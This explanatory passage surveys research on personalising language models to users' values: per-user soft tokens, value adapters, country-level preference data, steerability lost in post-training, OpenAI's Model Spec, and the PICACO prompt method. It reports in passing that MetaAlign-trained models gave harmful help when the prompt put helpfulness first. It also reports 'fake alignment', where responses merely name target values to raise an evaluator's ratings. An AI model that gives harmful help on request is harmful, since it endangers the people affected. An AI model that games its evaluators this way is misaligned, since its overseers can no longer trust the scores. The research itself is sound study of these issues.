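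A separate set for every user would be hard to learn from a few choices. In the version that Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used in *PRISM-X*, each user's soft tokens are therefore a mixture of shared ingredients:

e_i = V · w_i

All users share V, a bank of K components, each ten vectors long, but each user i has their own K weights, w_i. If Ben's choices resemble those of other people who like frank advice, training can give him weights similar to theirs, so he benefits from the comparisons they made.

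Each training example records a request, a preferred response, a rejected response and the person who chose. Training adjusts V, the users' weights and the language model together to reduce

α × (DPO loss with the user's own soft tokens) + (1 − α) × (DPO loss with generic soft tokens).

The user-specific term trains the model on how people differ. The generic term applies to the same comparison without regard to who made it, so the generic tokens pick up what users have in common. With α at 0.5, as in Li and colleagues' first two experiments, the two terms have equal weight. P-DPO is partly a learned prompt, since the soft tokens are placed where a written profile would go, but people can't read or correct them as they could a sentence.

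Li and colleagues first tested whether the method could separate people with opposite preferences. They took ten workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and relabelled the data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. Ordinary DPO produced longer summaries than the starting model. P-DPO produced long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three. No training example was empty, but an empty summary best satisfies the rule that shorter is always better. The researchers count this as success, and it does show that the model had learned which workers preferred which length. It also shows that training can push a simple preference too far, because a real reader who likes short summaries still wants some text.

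Their second experiment simulated six users, each with one written preference, such as for concise answers. GPT-4 chose between answers on their behalf, and P-DPO trained the model only on those choices. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 70% of comparisons, even when the starting model had the preference written in its prompt. So choices can convey a preference at least as well as a written instruction. But all six preferences had been written down, so the experiment can't show that P-DPO captures preferences that people can't put into words.

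A third experiment came closer. It used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people rated models' responses and described themselves and their preferences. When both methods had the written descriptions, P-DPO beat ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons, which suggests that the ratings contained information that the descriptions lacked. But GPT-4o judged these comparisons in place of the users. When Kirk and colleagues went back to 530 of those users, P-DPO was only marginally better than DPO on everyone's pooled ratings.

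### One adapter for each value

Another remedy is to train on values instead of people. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) trained one LoRA adapter for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined scheme. They had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict, with a defensible response for each side, and several LLM judges labelled the values each response expressed. For each value, they paired responses that strongly expressed it with responses that didn't, and expanded both into full advice. They then used DPO to train that value's adapter to favour the advice that expressed the value.

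When a user asks something, the system has to decide which adapters to switch on. A language model scores each value's relevance to the request, r_v, as 0, 0.5 or 1. A 57-item questionnaire supplies u_v, which is how much the user cares about that value compared with their own average. The system multiplies the two,

s_v = u_v × r_v,

and uses the adapters for the two values with the highest results. Suppose that self-direction and security are fully relevant to the job question and achievement is half relevant, and that Ben scores 1.5, −1 and 1 on them. The products are 1.5, −1 and 0.5, so he gets the adapters for self-direction and achievement. Anna's scores would bring in security.

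The system needs no training on Ben's own choices, and the same 19 adapters can serve every user. But it adds adapters together as if they were independent. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that two values in tension might partly cancel or interact in unexpected ways, which would matter if Anna cared strongly about both security and independence. They got their best results by combining the adapters with a prompt that named the chosen values, which fits Gârbacea's view that the approaches work together.

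### Training on data from many countries

If pooled training draws its raters from too few places, developers could gather preferences more widely. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did this in *PLURAL*, a dataset released in July 2026. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and kept the questions about how people ought to live and act. They then selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education.

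Survey answers are too terse to train on directly, so a language model generated five requests for advice for each respondent and each group of related questions. Each request came with one response that fitted the person's answers and one that went against them. In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred response advises against it. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

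The researchers trained a separate adapter with DPO for each of five countries, on top of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, an older study of managers' cultural values that was not used in the training data. An LLM judge placed each answer on a seven-point scale for one of nine cultural dimensions, and the error was the average distance from the country's own scores. Training reduced the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. The survey answers themselves seem to have helped. For India, 5,000 comparisons built from them reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the same number built from invented personas.

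People also noticed the change. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 evaluators. Of these, 104 compared responses from the trained models and the original model, and picked the one more typical of their country's values. The estimated chance of picking the trained model was 0.66 overall, with 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not clearly above chance. The other 72, in India and Brazil, compared the trained models with a model trained on an existing dataset of real people's preferences, and the overall figure of 0.57 was not significant. The researchers had chosen the dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most, so the differences would probably be harder to see in ordinary use.

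The trained models also differed much less than the countries do. The five countries' GLOBE profiles were 0.49 points apart on average and the five models' only 0.09, so the models kept about 18% of the variation. The error for India fell by 0.36 points, several times the typical distance between two of the trained models, so most of what the models learned was probably common to all five countries. SFT on the preferred responses kept up to 30% of the variation, so the training method accounts for some of the loss.

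Even a model that perfectly matched a country's typical values would reflect an average. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society stresses harmony, but that individual expression mattered more to them personally. Ben could have the same complaint about a model trained to match his country's typical values.

### Users without data

Personalised training is hard to apply to new users, because they have not provided anything to train on. P-DPO gives them the generic soft tokens, which behave much like pooled DPO and so favour the majority. Training a separate adapter on a handful of choices doesn't solve this, because the adapter tends to overfit.

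Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reply in *One Adapts to Any* that a reward model can be trained to adapt to new users. Their model scores a response with several shared functions and adds up the scores using weights specific to the user. During training, it adjusts the weights to a few of one person's comparisons and predicts that person's other comparisons. Training then uses the errors to improve the shared functions and the starting weights, so that the model needs fewer examples from the next person. People whose choices are hard to predict count for more, which keeps the model from neglecting unusual tastes. A developer would still have to use the reward model to guide the language model's answers.

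Augenstein and colleagues avoid training for each individual user by using a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. It takes examples of a user's requests and the responses that user wanted, and produces a LoRA adapter in one step. They train it on many other users, generating an adapter from some of each person's examples and testing it on the rest. They got much better results when they trained the hypernetwork to imitate a model that had the user's examples in its prompt, which makes the adapter largely a compact copy of what in-context learning would have done. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) generates adapters in a similar way from a written profile or a history.

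A system can also ask users about their preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often like worked examples too. The system then asks a new user a few informative questions and predicts the rest of the profile. This answers the objection, but it supports in-context learning just as much, because the finished profile could go straight into a prompt.

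### Whose data count

Someone must also choose whose preferences to train on. Learning from each user separately takes part of that choice away from the developer, since Ben's own picks determine his soft tokens. The developer still decides which values get an adapter, which countries to include, and which preferences to refuse.

Gârbacea's answer is "bounded personalization", in which tone, length and level of detail can follow the user freely, but factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them. Advice on Ben's job would probably fall in this middle group, so the case for personalising is weaker for his values than for his taste in formatting. Gârbacea wants public deliberation to set the limits and people to have a way to contest them.

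Agarwal and colleagues leave the question to others. When a survey respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL includes training examples that argue for that view. Yet the models' error on gender equality barely changed after training. The researchers suggest that the models' existing safety norms may have interfered. If so, Meta's earlier post-training of Llama outweighed the respondents' views.

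## The view that models should be trained to follow values given in the prompt

Llama's earlier post-training seems to have interfered when Agarwal and colleagues tried to train other values into it, and it may also interfere when a prompt asks for those values. Some researchers therefore want developers to train the model to act on whatever values users put in the prompt, so that one set of weights could serve users with different values, such as Ben and Anna.

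Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that perfect steerability would reduce several alignment problems to supplying the right context. To personalise a model, a developer would only need to find out who the user is and what they prefer. For steerable pluralism, someone would only need to specify the perspective. Current models are not perfectly steerable, and the main evidence for the third view is that ordinary post-training can make them less steerable.

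### An early attempt

In *MetaAlign*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models to follow preferences that the company running the model and the user each state at the start of the prompt. In the simplest case, each can ask the model to put safety first, ask it to put helpfulness first, or express no preference, which makes nine combinations. The researchers decided in advance which priority should win in each combination.

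The training data contains 38,900 examples covering more than 12,000 preferences. In one part, the same 800 harmful requests appear under all nine combinations, with a harmful answer in some cases and a safe one in others. Because the request doesn't change, the model can only predict the right answer from the stated preferences. Another part attaches random priorities to 10,000 harmless requests, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything once the prompt mentions safety. For 12,000 examples on debate questions, GPT-4 invented users with different backgrounds and wrote an answer to suit each one. Another 2,500 examples taught the model to cover as many opinions as possible when the user gave no background.

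ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5. On harmful requests, a higher score means that the model gave more of the help requested:

| Training of Llama 2 13B | Harmful requests, safety first | Harmful requests, helpfulness first | Debate questions, fit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful answers only | 2.14 | 2.72 | 4.37 |
| Helpful answers and refusals | 1.01 | 1.03 | 3.41 |
| MetaAlign (SFT, then DPO) | 1.04 | 4.69 | 4.98 |

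The model with ordinary refusal training behaved the same whichever priority the prompt gave, while the MetaAlign model switched almost completely. Refusal training also seems to have made answers to debate questions fit the user less well, but the answers became less helpful in general, so the model may not have lost steerability in particular. GPT-4 wrote many of the training answers and also judged how well answers fit the user, which probably favours MetaAlign.

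The 4.69 result also shows that training a model to follow any stated priority can make it give harmful help on request. Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies use their own part of the prompt to keep the model safe.

### What ordinary post-training does to steerability

Sorensen and colleagues tested steerability more broadly with Spectrum Suite, a collection of over 90 tasks from more than 40 sources. Many of the tasks concern one person's survey answers, opinions or chatbot preferences. Others involve poems in a particular format or random draws from a distribution. The prompt describes the task and gives some examples, such as one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model has to predict the next answer. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried three prompt formats on each post-trained model and reported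 the best.

Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training teaches. The loss was mostly specific to steerability. On eight ordinary tests of ability, run in the same way, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2.

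Post-training sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly. On the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, the Gemma base model predicted individuals' answers correctly 42.1% of the time and the post-trained version 40.4%. Confidence changed more. The base model gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 22%, and the post-trained model gave it less than 2%, when averaged on a log scale, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The predictions of a model this confident in wrong answers could be hard to change with a few examples.

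### Why a confident model needs more examples

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may give models very strong priors, meaning expectations they hold before reading the examples. They also suggest that models may have trained too much on tasks with one right answer, or been fitted too closely to particular benchmarks. They did not test which explanation is correct, but Bayes' rule shows how the first would work.

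Suppose a model has to judge whether Ben wants bold or cautious advice, and its prompt contains some of his past choices. Bayes' rule says that

odds of bold after the examples = odds of bold before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where each L is how many times likelier that choice would be if Ben wanted bold advice than if he wanted cautious advice. Assume that the choices are independent pieces of evidence and that each doubles the odds. The following numbers are only illustrative and do not come from any real model:

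| Examples in the prompt | Probability of bold, starting at 1 to 9 | Probability of bold, starting at 1 to 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 64% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 88% | 6% |
| 8 | 97% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 51% |

Four examples are enough to overturn odds of 1 to 9, but overturning odds of 1 to 999 takes ten. Both models respond equally to each example, but after four examples the second model would still give almost everyone cautious advice, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it was ignoring the prompt.

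The strength of RLHF training therefore affects how easily a prompt can steer the model. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, training multiplies the odds of the cautious answer by exp(β × the reward gap). If we treat the odds of giving each answer as the model's odds on what Ben wants, undoing this takes β × gap ÷ ln 2 extra examples. For a gap of 0.2 and a β of 20, that is about six. The number rises in proportion to β, so a user can in principle overcome the training but may need more examples than they have.

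Post-training could also reduce how much the model learns from each example. If each choice raised the odds by only 10%, it would take 24 choices to overturn even the mild prior of 1 to 9. If the model couldn't identify which choices were bold, no number of examples would be enough. A developer could address a strong prior by making the model less certain at the start, but a model that can't interpret the evidence needs to learn what the evidence means.

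### Training on many people's answers

Spectrum Tuning, the training method that Sorensen and colleagues propose, addresses both. It trains a base model on sequences from Spectrum Suite, each built from a single task, such as predicting one person's survey answers. A sequence begins with a description of the task, followed by pairs of questions and answers in random order. Training adjusts the weights to make each answer more probable given all the preceding text, but does not train the model to predict the descriptions or questions. In a random 20% of sequences, the method leaves out the description and does not train on the first answer, because the model would have no description or earlier answers to base it on.

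When the model predicts the first answer, it has only the description and the question. Different people answer the same kind of question differently, so the model does best by spreading its probability over the possible answers in roughly the proportions in which they occur. By the fifth answer it has seen four from the same person, and it predicts better if it uses them. The same training therefore rewards the model both for starting with a broad distribution and for narrowing it as it sees more answers, as steerability requires. The researchers train on the data only once, since a model that saw the same answers repeatedly could start to memorise them.

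They tested the method on tasks from sources not used in training. The tuned models gave the correct answers higher probability than the base models did in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in only 3 comparisons, tied in 10 and fell in 2. On tasks with free-text answers, the tuned models mostly matched the base models. They were also the best calibrated of the three versions in 9 of 15 comparisons, meaning their confidence most closely matched how often they were right.

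The method helped more with distributional pluralism. When the prompt contained only a question and a description of a population or random process, the tuned models matched the real spread of answers better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in 1. The post-trained models did worse than the base models in almost all of them. The tuned models also followed a description better than the base models. In 22 tasks with many correct answers, Sorensen and colleagues sampled 100 responses from each model. Given only a description, the tuned Gemma model averaged 40.5 different valid responses, compared with 6.2 for the post-trained version.

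Spectrum Tuning mostly preserves the base model's steerability and makes it easier to use. This is a modest result, but it may still be valuable if the alternative is to lose steerability in post-training. It also seems possible to recover some of the steerability that post-training has removed. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to post-trained models, average loss on multiple-choice tasks fell from 2.62 to 1.08, on a scale where the standard Spectrum-tuned models score 1 and the base models score 1.19.

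The tuned models are poor replacements for a chat assistant. They generally did worse than the post-trained versions on standard tests of ability and often failed to follow requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues accept that good chat performance and steerability might conflict so much that people will need separate models for each. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method works on much larger ones.

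### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Companies don't usually publish every difference between a base model and its post-trained version, so comparing released models can't show which part of post-training reduced steerability. Dierking and colleagues instead ran a controlled experiment in which they trained models to favour one side of a disagreement over values, kept everything else the same, and measured what happened to the other side.

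Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. The dimensions concern authority, individualism, uncertainty, achievement, long-term thinking and indulgence. Each question offers two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension. In one question, a person who disagrees with a team leader can defend their own view or defer to the leader's experience. GPT-4 generated the questions, and research students checked them.

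The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, making twelve copies per method and setting. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They kept back about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family, and measured three things:

- The default score is the share of questions on which the model prefers the trained side when the prompt names no perspective.
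- For steerability, the prompt describes one side as a principle and tells the model to answer according to it. A question counts only if the model follows the instruction for both sides.
- For recognition, the prompt contains the same description but asks which of the two actions expresses it. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

A model that chose at random would pass the steerability test on about a quarter of the questions, and one that always gave the same answer would pass on none. Llama's score started at 88% and fell to 27% after 48 training steps and to 0.9% by the end of SFT. Recognition fell from 76% to 11%. By then the model chose the trained side on almost every question by default. The results were almost the same for work and family, topics the training had not covered, so the model had learned more than answers to particular topics.

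RLHF and DPO had similar effects. In RLHF, steerability and recognition fell faster with a higher β (a weaker penalty). Disagreement among the simulated raters did not always help. When a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side, the reward model learned the majority's preference and applied it to nearly every question, and the default reached 93% at the highest β, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). When the labels were split 55 to 45, the reward model barely separated the two sides, and the default reached 70%.

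The DPO results are the most encouraging for people who want a model to have a default and still follow users. The default moved almost completely to the trained side at every β. Steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 0.5 but fell below 25% at a β of 20. So a model can have a strong default and remain steerable, at least when training stops early enough or uses a strong enough penalty.

### "Can't" and "won't"

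If Ben asks for advice that puts independence first and gets the usual cautious answer, the model may be unable to identify which advice fits his request, which Dierking and colleagues call a "can't" failure. Ben can then do little except explain in detail what each option means. Or the model may be able to identify the advice that fits but not give it, which they call a "won't" failure. A clearer instruction might help with this, and sometimes a developer will want the model to refuse.

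The recognition test separates "won't" failures, in which a model recognises both sides of a question but doesn't follow both instructions, from "can't" failures, in which it neither recognises both sides nor follows both instructions. Most of the failures in the experiment were "can't" failures.

The researchers then took the final Llama models from SFT, whose recognition and steerability were near zero, and trained them only to identify which action matched a description. They included both sides of every training question and never told the models to adopt either one. On the test questions, recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose their trained side by default 90% of the time. In terms of Bayes' rule, the training seems to have restored the models' ability to use the evidence more than it weakened their prior, because the default hardly moved.

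The recovery doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. Llama also started with higher steerability than recognition (88% versus 76%), so on at least 12% of questions it followed both instructions without passing the recognition test. In one of the twelve copies, the default did weaken a lot, to 35%.

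### How far the one-sided experiment applies

Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the loss. The researchers also had Llama answer without the options, in its own words, and an LLM judge rated how well each answer matched the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as a full match. When the instruction went against the training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12 during SFT. The final models picked the trained option on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction, but could still argue for the other side when asked. For a user like Ben, who wants written advice, the 5.12 rating is probably a better guide than the multiple-choice results.

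With RLHF, the written answers are also evidence against the claim that more pressure does more damage. Average steerability fell with longer training but not with a higher β. It ended between 4.3 and 5.5, and was lowest in the runs with a low β. In most RLHF settings, the model put less than 40% of its probability on the two letters it was supposed to choose between, so the multiple-choice scores often compare two answers it was unlikely to give. The same problem affects seven of the twelve copies after recognition training, although the five that kept at least half of their probability on the letters also averaged 95% for steerability.

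The training was deliberately extreme, pushing each model towards one side of one value for three passes through the data. Real post-training mixes many aims and usually includes practice at following instructions, which may protect steerability. GPT-4.1 mini was still highly steerable after OpenAI's post-training, before the experiment began. Dierking and colleagues say they are not describing deployed models. Their experiment shows that one-sided pressure can cause a loss of steerability, but not how much of this loss happens in practice. They also ran each configuration only once, so the size of the effects might differ in another run.

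The two studies also measure different abilities. Sorensen and colleagues mostly asked models to infer what a person would say from a few examples, whereas Dierking and colleagues told the model which principle to follow. A model might be good at following a stated principle but bad at inferring one from examples. Neither study tested a model on conversations in which several values matter at once.

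### Setting how often each view appears

Restoring steerability helps Ben only if his prompt mentions his values. Dierking and colleagues therefore propose a second change to training, for prompts that don't specify a view. The developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, such as half cautious and half bold, and training maximises the usual RLHF objective while keeping the model's mix of views close to that target.

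They prove two theorems about the best possible model under this rule. The first is that the rule changes only how often each view appears. Suppose ordinary RLHF has made the model prefer clear, well-supported cautious answers to vague ones. The rule changes the balance between cautious and bold answers, but the relative probabilities of clear and vague cautious answers stay exactly the same, as do those of good and bad bold answers. The developer can therefore bring back a minority view without undoing what the model learned in training about expressing it well.

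The second theorem gives the new balance:

new share of a view ∝ (its share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (its target share)^α, where α = β ÷ (β + η).

The shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller η makes training enforce the target more strictly. In the earlier example, a β of 20 gave odds of 55 to 1 in favour of the cautious answer. With a target of half and half and an η of 20, α is 0.5 and the odds fall to the square root of 55, about 7.4 to 1, so the bold answer appears 12% of the time instead of 2%. With an η of 5, it appears 31% of the time, and it never falls below 27% however high β goes.

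In practice, nobody can measure a model's exact mix of views on every question. Dierking and colleagues' method, stance-distribution matching, uses one LLM judge to pick out the prompts that involve a given value and another to rate several sampled answers to each prompt on a scale between the two sides. It combines the ratings across all those prompts and penalises the model if the overall mix differs from the target. A model could therefore meet a half-and-half target by being cautious about jobs and bold about travel, without giving different answers to the same question. The researchers think the overall mix is arguably the better thing to control, because a real user normally asks a question only once.

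They have tested this only in two small settings, each of which rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix for another. In both, the model moved towards the rewarded side on the first value and closer to the target mix on the second. They have not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability. Without a profile in the prompt, Ben would still get bold advice only by chance.

### What OpenAI lets users change

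A company that trains models to follow users' values has to decide which instructions the models should not follow. OpenAI sets this out in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced a new version in October 2026, says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

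Under the Spec, OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This resembles MetaAlign, where the company and the user each had their own part of the prompt and a fixed rule settled conflicts between them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) explains that only the Spec itself can set the highest, "root-level" rules. Users can override "user-level" principles, but only explicitly. "Guidelines" are weaker defaults that the context can override implicitly.

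The new version drops most of OpenAI's detailed style guidance and tells the model to adapt to what people prefer, so style is now mostly up to the user. Values are harder to change. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer that the user wants one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. If Ben asks for the strongest case for leaving his job, the model should make it. If he has only mentioned how much he loves his independence, the model can consider that when working out what he wants, but it shouldn't slant its account of the risks to please him.

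That limits how far a model should go in adapting to examples. Spectrum Tuning rewards a model for predicting what a person will say from a few of their answers, and a good prediction of what Ben would say about his job may be what he would like to hear. Under the Spec, the model should aim closer to what he would want after thinking it over. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and it can raise these points. But it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. For Ben, that could mean pointing out how long his savings would last and then helping him with whichever plan he chooses.

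OpenAI can also change which rules are fixed and which are adjustable. The October 2026 version moved the principle on controlling and communicating the side effects of the model's actions from root level to user level, but kept the red lines and the basic order of authority. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they do not yet fully do so.

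## Whether one prompt can serve several values or groups

Ben's profile has so far put one value first, but most people want several things at once. Suppose he now has a baby daughter, and his profile asks for advice that respects both his independence and his need for a steady income. The model might write about independence and leave out the income. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PICACO*, use the term "instruction bottleneck" for a model's tendency to neglect some of the values when one prompt contains several, even when they don't conflict.

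In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to reflect four Schwartz values, and GPT-4o rated how far its answers expressed each one, from 1 to 5. Universalism scored 4.17 (4.04 without the instruction), self-direction 3.88 (3.61), stimulation 2.35 (1.85) and hedonism 1.87 (1.26). The instruction raised every score but left the order unchanged, so the model still expressed stimulation and hedonism much less than the other two values. Some of this is reasonable, since many questions give no natural reason to bring up pleasure-seeking.

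### What PICACO tries to maximise

PICACO searches for a better instruction and leaves the weights alone. Its starting point is a measure called total correlation, which combines several amounts of mutual information. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For values v₁ to v_K and a response y,

total correlation = I(v₁; y) + … + I(v_K; y) − I(v₁, …, v_K; y).

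The terms that are added give what the response reveals about each value separately, and the term that is subtracted gives what it reveals about all of them jointly. Suppose there are two values, each equally likely to be present or absent:

| Case | I(v₁; y) | I(v₂; y) | I(v₁, v₂; y) | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values always coincide and the response copies them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
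| The values are independent and the response reports both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 bits |
| The values are independent and the response reveals only whether they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 bit |

When the values coincide, one bit of information covers both, so the sum counts it twice but the joint term only once. When they are independent, the sum counts nothing twice. If a response reveals only whether the values differ, we learn nothing about either one alone, so only the joint term is nonzero.

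Jiang and colleagues argue that maximising this measure makes a response as compatible as possible with all the values. For independent values that doesn't follow, because a response that ignores both also scores 0, the same as one that reports both. In practice the user has also fixed the values in advance, and a response can't carry information about something that was never uncertain. Total correlation is therefore better seen as the inspiration for PICACO's working score, which is roughly

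β × [log q_ω(v₁) + … + log q_ω(v_K)] − log q_φ.

Here q_ω and q_φ are two evaluators. For q_ω, GPT-4o-mini rates how well a response expresses each value, and PICACO converts the ratings into probabilities. Because the score adds logarithms, one very low rating is costly, which favours balance. The other evaluator, q_φ, detects copying. It compares the response with the request and with a reference text about the values, such as the model's own explanation of them:

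q_φ = 1 + similarity to the reference text − similarity to the request.

A response that lectures Ben on the meaning of independence but barely mentions his job has a high q_φ and loses points. The number β sets the weight given to expressing the values relative to avoiding copying.

PICACO then alternates between collecting better responses and rewriting the instruction, for up to ten rounds. To collect responses, it runs the current best instruction on 50 sample requests, adds the results to those from earlier rounds, and keeps the ten highest-scoring responses to each request. To rewrite the instruction, it shows a language model (usually the one being aligned) four earlier instructions, labelled from poor to good, and asks for a better one. It picks the candidate most likely to produce responses like those it kept. Many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so PICACO estimates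 them by generating ten responses and measuring how closely they resemble each kept response.

The result is one instruction for each set of values, which can be placed before any request. An instruction written for Gemini 1.5 Flash tells it to look for balanced resolutions when values conflict. One written for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, is a checklist that requires the model to acknowledge the user's feelings, cite a law or norm, include a proverb, custom or story, and name two risks with safeguards. The checklist would certainly get tradition into Ben's answer, but the answer could include a proverb about family without taking tradition seriously in its advice.

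### Results on five sets of values

Jiang and colleagues tested two sets of four Schwartz values. The one they call Confucianism contains benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and the one they call modern liberalism contains universalism, self-direction, hedonism and stimulation. Three more sets use eight helpful and harmless values, such as coherence, level of detail, fairness and non-toxicity. They compared PICACO with the plain request, with URIAL's fixed demonstrations (adapted to name the Schwartz values where needed), and with OPRO, which also has a model rewrite the instruction repeatedly but does not penalise copying. GPT-4o judged 800 test requests for each set:

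| Model and value set | Plain request | URIAL | OPRO | PICACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo: Confucianism | 3.41 | 3.62 | 3.71 | 3.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo: modern liberalism | 2.66 | 3.03 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo: helpful and harmless | 3.89 | 4.10 | 4.29 | 4.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo: helpful only | 3.89 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo: harmless only | 3.89 | 4.09 | 4.15 | 4.17 |
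| Llama 3.1 8B: Confucianism | 3.29 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 3.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: modern liberalism | 2.67 | 3.03 | 2.93 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: helpful and harmless | 3.98 | 4.09 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: helpful only | 3.98 | 4.08 | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: harmless only | 3.98 | 4.07 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: Confucianism | 3.44 | 3.71 | 3.76 | 3.79 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: modern liberalism | 2.72 | 2.98 | 3.01 | 3.25 |
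| Gemini 1.5 Flash: helpful and harmless | 3.88 | 4.25 | 4.30 | 4.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: helpful only | 3.88 | 4.27 | 4.33 | 4.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash: harmless only | 3.88 | 4.25 | 4.22 | 4.31 |

PICACO scores higher than the plain request in every test, by 0.13 to 0.53 points. With Llama, it scores below URIAL on both Schwartz sets and 0.004 points below OPRO on the combined helpful and harmless set. With GPT-3.5, it also scores below OPRO on the combined set. With Gemini, it scores higher than all three, but an instruction that only lists the four Confucian values scores higher still, at 3.84.

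Many of the gaps between PICACO and other methods are probably too small to matter. PICACO's full formula has one more term, which measures copying in responses written without any instruction. This term is the same for every candidate instruction, so it should hardly affect which one PICACO selects. Yet removing it lowered the average score on three value sets from 3.73 to 3.68, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

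The scores for the three helpful and harmless sets all average the same eight ratings, so the plain request gets the same score on each. GPT-3.5 was already close to perfect on the harmless values. On the combined set, over three quarters of PICACO's gain came from answers that were longer or drew on more expertise, so that gain is weak evidence that the method reconciles competing values.

Jiang and colleagues also compared PICACO with training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 1,500 examples expressing at least three of the Confucian values, and then listed the values in its prompt. It scored 3.26, slightly below the model without fine-tuning given the same prompt (3.31) and well below PICACO (3.79). They suspect the model overfitted to so little data. For modern liberalism, they found fewer than 50 suitable examples, so they couldn't run the comparison. Prompting has an advantage here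 because a developer can describe a new combination of values far more easily than collect training data for it.

The bottleneck remained as the number of helpful and harmless values rose from two to four, six and eight. Overall scores tended to fall, but PICACO kept a larger gain over the plain request and a more even spread across the values than simply listing them did. On the Schwartz sets, listing the values worked much better with o4-mini than with GPT-3.5 or Llama. This suggests that newer models that reason before answering may be less affected by the bottleneck, though the evidence comes from only one such model.

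### Naming a value without acting on it

Some responses scored well by mentioning the values and doing little else. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "When my interactions are compassionate", GPT-3.5 under one rival prompt replied that such interactions uphold benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and create a harmonious environment. The evaluator rated this answer 10, 8, 7 and 9 for the four values. With PICACO's instruction, the model described treating people with kindness and building trust. The evaluator rated this answer only 10, 6, 3 and 6, although it had more substance.

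Jiang and colleagues call this fake alignment. To correct for it, they multiply the average rating on the Schwartz sets by a separate relevance rating divided by five. This correction can change which method scores highest. On Confucianism with GPT-3.5, a prompt that has the model reason about the values before answering had a higher average rating than PICACO, 4.07 against 3.95. But its answers were much less relevant, and after the correction it scored 3.03 against PICACO's 3.79. Penalising irrelevance seems right, but the result then depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

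PICACO's own answers can have the same weakness. The researchers paired self-direction with conformity, which lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, and asked the model to complete "When I am perseverant, I...". The completion contained praise for the model's "self-directed approach", followed by a claim that perseverance shows conformity to the principles of diligence. The researchers present this as thoughtful integration, but it seems closer to redefining conformity so that it no longer conflicts with self-direction.

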